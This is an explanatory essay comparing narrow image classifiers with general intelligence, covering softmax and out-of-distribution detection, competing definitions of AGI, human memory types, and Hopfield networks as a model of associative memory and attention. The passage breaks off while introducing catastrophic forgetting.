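# General intelligence and narrow classifiers: what an AI system needs to match ordinary human recognition and memory

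## What a classifier does, and what general intelligence is supposed to add

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. A spam filter has two categories, and an image classifier may have a thousand. Both are narrow systems, built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human mental abilities, though there are competing definitions. Recognition is useful for comparing the two because classifiers do one part of it very well, and people do the other parts mostly without noticing.

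Suppose Ines walks into a hardware shop and sees a grey terrier beside the paint. She recognises him as Otto, her colleague Tom's dog, whom she met once, in a park, eight months ago. Tom works from another city, so she wonders what Otto is doing there. A classifier given a photograph of the scene would output "dog", which is correct but leaves out which dog it is, whose it is, and why its presence is surprising.

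### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a photograph is an array of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in all. The simplest classifier, which Maji (2026) describes in lecture slides, has 3,072 numbers, called weights, for each category, so ten categories need 30,720 weights. To score a category, the program multiplies each number in the image by the matching weight, then adds up the results and one constant.

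Modern classifiers run many layers of calculation before that step. The layers turn pixels into features, which are numbers that help tell the categories apart. Training produces these features, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the usual division of a classifier into a feature extractor and a final scoring layer. One widely used model computes scores for 1,000 categories from 768 features.

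Scores can be negative or larger than one, so they are not probabilities. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works this through for a classifier with three categories. Suppose training has barely begun and the input is a photograph of a terrier, which a person has labelled "dog".

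| Category | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability | Correction from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | down, 0.21 |
| chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 | down, 0.69 |
| dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 | up, 0.90 |

The classifier outputs "chicken" with 69% probability, but the picture shows a dog. Training measures this error by the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is about 2.30 for "dog" at 0.10; it would have been 0.37 if the picture had shown a chicken. The last column of the table gives the direction in which each score should move, and the size of each entry is the gap between the probability and the right answer (1 for "dog", 0 for the others). The training program changes the weights slightly to move the scores in that direction, then repeats this for every labelled photograph, usually going through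 the whole collection many times.

The developers then test the classifier on photographs they held back from training. A program that had merely stored its training pictures would fail this test. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on 50,000 small pictures in ten categories and tested it on 10,000 others. It got about 5% of them wrong, which made it a good classifier by the standards of 2016.

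### A picture of something else

Suppose the three-category classifier has finished training, and the photograph of Otto in the shop now scores 1.0 for cat, 0.3 for chicken and 2.2 for dog. These scores give probabilities of 0.21, 0.10 and 0.69, so the classifier outputs "dog". Ines then points the camera at a tin of paint.

The network has no score for paint, but in the standard set-up, as *COMBOOD* (2026) defines it, a trained network gives every image a label from its list. The probabilities offer little warning that an image fits none of the labels, because they must add up to one and so cannot all be low. Softmax also discards the general level of the scores and keeps only the differences between them. If the paint tin got −3.0, −3.7 and −1.8, each score would be four points lower than Otto's, a sign that the tin resembles nothing on the list. The probabilities would still be 0.21, 0.10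 and 0.69, so the network would label the tin a dog with the same confidence as it labelled Otto.

Trained networks really do behave like this. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. They put much of the blame on the exponential in softmax, which turns a modest lead in score into a huge lead in probability. (A lead of five points means odds of about 148 to 1.)

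An obvious fix is to reject any image whose top probability falls below a threshold. This works better than one might expect from the 91%, because real digits tended to get even higher values than noise did. In a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top probability about 90% of the time. Images that resemble the valid categories are much harder to catch. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) checked the test pictures of ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 categories, and found 655 outsiders that belong to none of them, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". They combined eight strong classifiers with 21 methods for detecting outsiders, including some that use raw scores or features rather than probabilities. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the valid pictures, the best combination still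 accepted 64% of the outsiders.

The set was designed to be hard. On a collection of plant photographs, one of the same classifiers let through only 1.2%. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried models that compare an image with the written names of the categories, so a name can be added to the list without retraining. When a language model supplied names of similar things outside the list, the lowest share let through was about 51%. When the researchers supplied the true names of the 655 outsiders, it fell to 6%. This second test could not serve as a working detector, because it requires knowing the outsiders' names in advance. But it shows that the best models' features were mostly good enough to tell a Denison barb from an electric ray, and that the models lacked a category for the barb.

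Outsiders are one form of a broader problem called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets later. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers count only wholly new classes as out-of-distribution, while others include changes of style, setting or domain. The wider sense is more useful here. A paint tin is a new class, a pencil sketch of Otto is a familiar class in a new style, and Otto among the paint may be a familiar class in a new setting, if the training photographs showed dogs mostly on grass. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection doesn't show how a classifier handles these changes, because those photographs resemble the ones it was trained on.

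Shift matters most when nobody checks the output. Shin and Kim point out that working systems often accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed. They propose comparing each new image with stored features from training images of the predicted category, to check whether a predicted "dog" resembles the dogs the network classified correctly before. Their check helped most under natural shifts. On ordinary ImageNet images, it gained less than half a percentage point for two versions of one model.

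### What Ines did

Ines's few seconds in the shop contain at least five abilities that the label "dog" leaves out.

She identified an individual within a category. The dog also reminded her of Tom, who was not in the picture, and this is association. She also used scene context, the surroundings of an object that help or mislead recognition. The park where she first met Otto would have helped her recognize him, but the shelves of paint did not. She could still use the surroundings to notice that something was odd. Dogs often turn up in shops, so a program with good statistics on where dogs appear would not flag the photograph as unusual. It was odd because this particular dog was in this particular city, and to notice that, Ines had to know already which dog it was and where its owner lives.

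Ines had learned all this from one encounter, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel's network had an average of 5,000 training pictures per category. This comparison somewhat overstates her advantage, because she had seen thousands of dogs before she met Otto and needed to learn only what set him apart. Even so, nobody collected labelled photographs of Otto for her. Her memory of him also lasted eight months, and the other dogs she presumably met in that time did not erase it.

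Psychologists divide such memory into several kinds. Engineers usually use "image recognition" to mean naming a category, whereas psychologists use "recognition memory" to mean the ability to tell that something has been met before. It may be only a feeling of familiarity, such as a sense of having seen a dog somewhere, or it may include details of the earlier meeting. Recall is producing a remembered item without being shown it, as Ines does with the dog's name, "Otto". Recall is usually harder than recognition, but the psychologist Endel Tulving found that with the right cue people can recall words they had just failed to recognise, so one is not simply a weaker version of the other.

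Associative memory is memory in which one item, or part of it, brings back another or the whole. A glimpse of grey fur behind a shelf might have been enough to trigger it. Episodic memory holds particular events, such as the afternoon in the park, with what happened, where and when. Working memory is the small amount of information a person is holding and manipulating at the moment. Ines uses it to put "Otto is here" next to "Tom lives elsewhere" and form a question. These are labels for functions, and a single act can draw on most of them at once.

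### Where a machine could keep Otto

One candidate is the weights, which store everything a classifier has learned. They usually stay fixed while the classifier is in use, so it treats the thousandth photograph of Otto the same way as the first. A developer could add "Otto" as a category. The textbook's classifier for clothing photographs has ten categories and 7,840 weights, so an eleventh category would need only 784 more weights, plus some labelled pictures and another round of training. But training a network on something new can destroy what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Learning new things over time while keeping the old is called continual learning, which Ines does without trying.

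General-purpose models are large models trained on broad data that can do many tasks when instructed. Besides their weights, they can hold information in the context window, which is the text and images a model can take into account at one time. If Ines gives such a model a photograph with the caption "Otto, Tom's terrier", it can use that photograph to answer a question about the scene in the shop without any change to its weights. The information is available only while it stays in the window. The nearest human counterpart is working memory, though the likeness is loose because a context window can hold whole documents word for word.

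The third place is external memory, meaning notes or records stored outside the weights and fetched when needed. The software around a model, its harness, could save a line such as "grey terrier, Otto, belongs to Tom, met in the park" and copy it back into the context window months later. As with a diary, something has to prompt a search for the right entry. For Ines, seeing the dog was enough. A harness that searches its notes by keyword needs a suitable word, and "dog" might return several hundred entries.

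A vision-language model is a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text, so Ines could ask it whose dog this is, a question for which a classifier has no category. Its text also comes from a softmax, because a language model predicts each next piece of text from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, as Dive into Deep Learning notes. By repeating this prediction, it can build answers that were not listed beforehand. But it has grounds to answer "Otto" only if its weights, context window or external memory hold something about Otto.

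### The term AGI

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in almost any part of industrial or military work. This definition does not contrast such systems with narrow AI.

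A separate group drew that contrast a few years later. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI", and Goertzel asked friends for a less provocative title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI". Goertzel and Pennachin disliked "strong", partly because its opposite, "weak", seemed unfair to a program like the chess machine Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. The book came out in 2005 by Goertzel's account, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007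 as the year Goertzel popularised the term.

*Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, still defines AGI by contrast with systems that translate or play games well but cannot apply what they have learned elsewhere. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) treats level of skill and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A classifier that beats Ines at naming dog breeds exceeds her in skill at that task, but not in generality. Ines is not totally general either, since Goertzel grants that no real-world intelligence ever is.

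### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show how close machines have come to doing what Ines did, each useful for a different question. Theory can establish whether a network of a given size can store associations, and how many, but not what a particular trained system does. Experiments on people establish the level of ability a machine has to match. Without them, researchers would have to guess that level and would probably set it too high. When researchers give people and machines the same photographs, they can isolate one ability and compare mistakes as well as scores, though only under laboratory conditions.

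Test batteries cover many abilities, but whether a system counts as general depends heavily on which abilities the designers included and how they weighted them. Daily use exposes systems to cluttered scenes, strangers and the passing of months, which tests mostly lack, but when a system fails in daily use, it is often hard to find out why. Developers and researchers also give their own judgments on whether machines have reached human-level generality. These judgments are rather good evidence of how the speaker defines AGI, but weak evidence of what a system can do, especially when the speaker sells it.

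## Definitions of general intelligence and what each requires

A machine that could never recognise Otto might still count as generally intelligent under some definitions. Definitions of general intelligence usually specify a range of tasks and a way of scoring a system on them. Most well-known definitions do not mention recognition, so whether they require a system to do what Ines did depends on how much tasks like hers contribute to the score.

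### Universal intelligence

The most mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took ten definitions by psychologists and reduced them to one idea: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can interact with, from a coin-guessing game to a town. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations, along with a number called the reward that shows how well the agent is doing. The agent's score is

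$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sign $\sum$ means adding up over all of them.
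- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

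Equal weights would not work, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

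Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the others gets 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets slightly more, 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525. Deep Blue does much worse than this specialist because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, which gives it a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations.

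The ranking of the two agents depends on the reference machine, because the same environment can need a longer program on a different computer. If the second environment takes three bits instead of two, the weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist drops to 0.45, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Switching reference machines can lengthen a program by at most the size of a translator between them, but even a ten-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple.

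Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can change the scores drastically. They start from any behaviour that a computer could produce, such as doing nothing. They construct an environment that works normally as long as the agent sticks to this behaviour, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it dominates the sum. On that machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. A similar construction can make AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on its own reference machine, score almost nothing. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The scores are therefore meaningful only relative to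 a reference machine, and the theory does not settle which one to use.

The measure requires memory wherever reward depends on the past. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can go up or down and earns a reward whenever its action differs from the one before. The crude learner misses this pattern because its table leaves out its own previous action, while an agent with a slightly longer history finds it. Learning speed also matters because each reward in this game is half the size of the last, so an agent that misses the first three can collect at most an eighth of the total.

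What Ines did would add very little to her score, though, because a world with dogs, colleagues and cities in it presumably takes a long program to describe. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would do well, since much of the brain is set up to process signals from human senses. Their definition also doesn't depend on how an agent works inside, so a machine with a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments.

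### Learning efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, rather than how well it performs them. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled at tasks neither was told about in advance.

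On this view, high skill at one task shows very little about general intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing the solution into the program by hand or by supplying more data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations together with good responses and, in a new situation, looks up the nearest stored one. With enough stored cases, it could play any video game well but do nothing else. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

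People still tend to infer intelligence from skill, which usually works for humans but can fail for programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks, but a chess program can reach the same level without those abilities.

Chollet's formal definition distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen copy of the system's ability at one task. A trained classifier is a skill program, and the learning system is the untrained network together with its training procedure.

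Suppose two programs both pick Otto out from other terriers 95% of the time, one after seeing 5,000 photographs of him and the other after seeing one. They are equally skilled, but the second learned far more efficiently, provided both started with the same knowledge. If the second program came with a detailed model of terriers built in, much of the credit would belong to its developer. Ines's prior experience counts in the same way, because the thousands of dogs she saw before Otto were practice.

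Chollet says that this definition covers memory, but he does not specify how long a memory must last. A program that learned to recognize Otto from one photograph but could not recognize him the next day could do as well as Ines on a test that ended the same afternoon. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts quick learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. An elderly doctor who is slow to learn new software, for example, may still be brilliant at diagnosis. Chollet might not object, since he offers the definition as a useful guide for research and says that others may be valid.

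### Levels of performance and the value of work

A less theoretical approach compares machines with people, task by task. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems on a grid by performance and generality. Above level 0 (no AI), the performance levels are Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (at or above the 90th percentile), Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso", at or above the 99th percentile), and Superhuman (better than everyone). A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

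In 2023 Deep Blue was rated level 4 in the narrow column, and ChatGPT level 1 in the general column. A classifier that names dog breeds better than 99% of skilled adults would also be at level 4 in the narrow column, but its level depends on how the task is defined. If half of those adults beat it once the test includes pencil sketches, it is only Competent at naming dogs in pictures of all kinds. Adding another thousand breeds would not move it into the general column, because it would still do only one kind of task and would not learn new ones by itself.

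The grid has only two columns, so it cannot show much between them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead use five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these levels as based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

The grid covers part of what Ines did, since learning new skills is on the list. But a system counts as Competent AGI if it reaches the median on most tasks, so it could fail at remembering individuals and still qualify. Morris and colleagues also judge capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. Definitions based on a battery of human tests check memory more directly. One example is the "well-educated adult" standard in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025).

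OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the three-environment example, this means weighting environments by pay instead of simplicity. Ines isn't paid to recognise Otto, but teachers, nurses and receptionists all have to remember individuals, often for years. A system without lasting memory would struggle in those jobs, though it might still outperform people at most others. The definition concerns results, so the system could also keep written notes.

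Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that nobody could assess a system against this definition, because the set of tasks to test keeps growing. That seems too strong, since one could sample jobs as economists sample prices. But the result would depend on which jobs were sampled, and it would change with the economy even if the system stayed the same.

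### Are people general?

Chollet, Morris and colleagues, and OpenAI all define general intelligence by comparison with people. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, think this is a mistake because human intelligence is specialised. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, and they do not notice the many things they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write.

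The mathematical side of the argument uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose three photographs are labelled "dog", and a program has to guess whether a fourth is labelled "dog" or "cat". If every way of labelling the four photographs is equally likely, the fourth label is "cat" half the time, whatever the first three were, so a program that guesses "dog" does no better than one that guesses "cat". To beat chance, a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, and the same assumptions would make it do worse in some other world.

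Neither argument shows that people are narrow in the sense that matters here. Carlsen's losses reflect his skill at one game, not the range of things he can do, which includes cooking, holding a conversation and recognising his friends' dogs. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those without any pattern, and Chollet points out that problems in the actual universe are not distributed that way. The theorem also applies to every machine anyone could build, so it cannot show that people are more specialised than something else.

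Chollet nevertheless agrees that human intelligence is specialised, and his evidence is better because it concerns problems that people can understand. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

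Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, in that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Hassabis is right that something can be general without being good at every possible problem. But "enough time, memory and data" is a large assumption. With those resources, a short program that tried every possible solution until one fitted the data could also learn an enormous range of things, and Legg and Hutter had already observed that such a search might not require much intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. What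 Ines did was impressive because she had only one meeting and a few seconds.

Chollet's position, that generality is a matter of degree over a stated range of tasks, therefore seems the most sensible. On this view, people are general over a wide range of human tasks and poor at most others. For ordinary recognition, it matters little whether we call that "general", because a machine that cannot learn to recognize a dog after meeting it once falls short of people either way.

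Goldfeder and colleagues think the word "general" matters because it sets the field's target, and researchers who equate generality with human ability may end up merely imitating people. They propose a different target, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks people cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition without the comparison to humans, but they don't define "useful".

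Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, so the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. This is plausible for proteins and laundry but less convincing for the hardware shop, where Ines's question drew on a particular dog, a colleague and a city at once. Separate specialized systems would have to exchange that information constantly. They grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and the tasks in the hardware shop probably do.

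Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a statistical factor shared across mental tests. Since 1904 they have known that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same kind of analysis on 19 language models and five tests, and one factor accounted for 90%, partly because later models did better on every test. This percentage describes differences within a group, so the models' scores could still rise and fall together even if all 19 lacked lasting memory.

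### The definitions side by side

The same system can meet one definition of general intelligence and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. It checked the claim against several families of definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held up only under definitions based on performance. Definitions based on learning efficiency did not support it, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. A single author did the scoring, so the exact verdicts are open to dispute, but the disagreement between definitions is clear.

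None of the five definitions below requires a human-like method. The Turing test comes closer to requiring one, since a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Legg and Hutter complain that a machine might have to fake typing errors to pass it.

| Definition | Breadth | Learning efficiency | Lasting memory | Human-like method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | All computable environments, simple ones weighted most | Indirectly, where slow learners lose reward | Only where reward depends on it | No |
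| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | A stated range of tasks | Yes, this is the measure | Memory included, duration not set | No, but a fair test assumes human-like starting knowledge |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | A wide range of non-physical tasks | New skills required, speed not set | Not stated | No |
| Economic value (OpenAI) | Most economically valuable work | No | Only as far as the work needs it | No |
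| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Any human task, plus useful others, learned as needed | Yes, measured by speed | Not stated | No |

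## How associations and memories can be stored: the theory

None of the definitions above requires a particular kind of memory. A plain classifier is a poor basis for memory because its calculation runs in one direction, from pixels to a label. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, by the physicist John Hopfield (1982), describes a network that runs in a loop. Every unit receives the outputs of all the others, so the units that hold a correct part of a memory can correct the rest.

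### Completing a memory from a part

Each unit in a Hopfield network holds the value 1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but noted that 1 and −1 let the network store more.) A memory is a pattern of values, one for each unit. In a network that stored a memory of Otto, some units might represent his coat and size, and others his name and owner.

To store a pattern, the program looks at every pair of units. If the pattern gives both units the same value, the program adds 1 to the weight of the connection between them. If the values differ, it subtracts 1. For several patterns, the storage rule is

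$$T_{ij} = \sum_{s} p_i^{s}\, p_j^{s}, \qquad T_{ii} = 0$$

where $p_i^s$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $s$, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$. One exposure to each pattern is enough.

To recall a pattern, the program sets the units to a cue, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, and then updates them one at a time in random order. Each unit multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between the two and adds up the results. It takes the value 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The program stops when no unit changes any more.

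Suppose a network of four units has stored the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Units 1 and 3 have the same value, as do units 2 and 4, so the weight between the units in each pair is 1. The other four weights are −1. The cue is (1, 1, 1, −1), which is the stored pattern with the second unit flipped.

| Unit | Value in the cue | Sum from the other three units | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
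| 2 | 1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

Only unit 2 changes, which returns the network to (1, −1, 1, −1). The update order doesn't matter here, because the other three units keep their values whether or not unit 2 has already changed.

Hopfield showed that this process has to stop somewhere, using a quantity he called the energy:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

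Here $s_i$ is the current value of unit $i$. The energy is low when pairs of units agree with the weights between them. Because the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ equals the weight from $j$ to $i$, every change of a unit lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop changing. In the example, the energy is 0 for the cue and −6 for the restored pattern. People often picture this process as a ball rolling into the nearest valley, with a valley for each memory.

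Some valleys do not correspond to stored patterns. The mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1) also has an energy of −6, so a cue with three flipped units ends up there. With two flipped units, the result depends on which unit updates first. Larger networks can also settle into blends of stored patterns. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

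The same mechanism can link different items. If half the units describe a dog and the other half describe its owner, Tom, a cue containing only the dog's half can recover Tom's half. Hopfield's example was a journal reference that the network should recover from one author and the year, even if the author's name is misspelled. Moving from one complete memory to the next was much harder. Hopfield added connections that pushed the network from each pattern towards its successor, but it never got through more than four in a row, and it did not follow even those faithfully. He also assumed that something else had already extracted the features from an image, so a Hopfield network could take its input from a classifier's feature layers but could not replace them.

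### How much fits

All the patterns share the same weights, so each one adds noise to the recall of the others. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half came back with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest turned into patterns quite different from the originals. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods that physicists had developed for disordered magnets to calculate that a very large network can store at most 0.138 patterns per unit. At that limit, about 1.5% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong, and beyond it recall breaks down. By this formula, a network of 1,000 units can hold about 138 patterns, each recalled with about 15 wrong units. If recall must be perfect, the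 limit drops to roughly the number of units divided by twice its natural logarithm, which is about 72 patterns for 1,000 units.

These figures assume random patterns, and two grey terriers resemble each other much more than random patterns do. In a network of 100 units, two random patterns differ in about 50 of them. When Hopfield stored two patterns that differed in 30 units, the network usually kept both, but when they differed in only 10, it often merged them into one.

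An overloaded network loses all its memories. Hopfield suggested limiting each weight to the range from −3 to 3, so that new patterns gradually overwrite old ones and the network can still recall the recent ones.

Even a badly overloaded network can do something like recognition memory. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, far too many to recall any of them. But the units initially changed faster when the cue was unfamiliar, and this difference was usually enough to tell old patterns from new ones. In another version, with a higher threshold for switching units on, all the units switch off when a cue resembles nothing the network has stored. A standard classifier has no equivalent response to unfamiliar input.

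### From Hopfield networks to attention

138 patterns is a small number for a network with a thousand units and almost half a million connections. Later researchers increased the capacity by changing the energy function. In the original function, the energy depends on the square of the match between the current state and each stored pattern, so many weak matches can together outweigh a strong one. Higher powers give the best match more relative weight, and an exponential gives it even more.

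Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to units that can hold any number, with this update rule:

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{T} \xi)$$

- $\xi$ (xi) is the current state, which starts as the cue.
- $X$ is a table with one column for each stored pattern.
- $X^T\xi$ is the list of matches between the cue and the patterns. For each match, the program multiplies the cue and the pattern unit by unit and adds up the results.
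- $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly the rule favours the best match.

Softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, here turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The new state is the average of the stored patterns, using these weights.

Suppose the four-unit network stores (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1), and the cue is again (1, 1, 1, −1). The matches are 2 and −2. With $\beta$ = 1, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so the new state is (0.96, −1, 1, −0.96), and one update has almost restored the first pattern. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the new state is (0.76, −1, 1, −0.76), which mixes in more of the second pattern.

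Almost the same calculation runs inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. An operation called attention compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens in the context window, converts the matches into shares with softmax, and returns the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

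$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The query acts as the cue and the keys as the stored patterns. The factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ replaces $\beta$, so keys with four entries would give 0.5, as in the blurrier example.

A Hopfield network returns the same patterns it compares, whereas attention compares keys and returns values, which the transformer computes with separate learned weights. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) therefore limits the exact match between the two calculations to a single unit of attention without these learned conversions. The difference is an advantage for association, because a key that describes grey fur can return a value that carries the name "Tom".

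So language models have an associative memory, in a fairly precise sense, but it holds only what is in the context window. The equivalence explains how a model can use a captioned photograph of Otto later in the same conversation, but not how it could recognise him eight months later.

When several stored patterns resemble each other, attention can retrieve an average of them instead of a single memory. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention in the early layers of a transformer mostly averages over all the stored patterns, while later layers average over smaller groups. Averaging is useful for summarising a sentence but less useful for telling Otto from another grey terrier.

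They prove that the number of random patterns such a network can keep apart grows exponentially with the number of units. In the two cases they work out, however, their formula guarantees only about 7 patterns for 20 units and about 11 for 75, although the number rises steeply from there. The network also stores each pattern as a separate column of $X$, so twice as many patterns need twice as much storage. The original Hopfield network stored all its patterns in a fixed set of weights, which limited how many it could hold.

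### Why new learning can erase old learning

Ordinary training also stores everything a network learns in a fixed set of weights. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that this can fail badly. They trained a small network to do sums. It first learned the 17 sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it made no mistakes. Then it learned the sums that contain a 2, without more practice on the first set.

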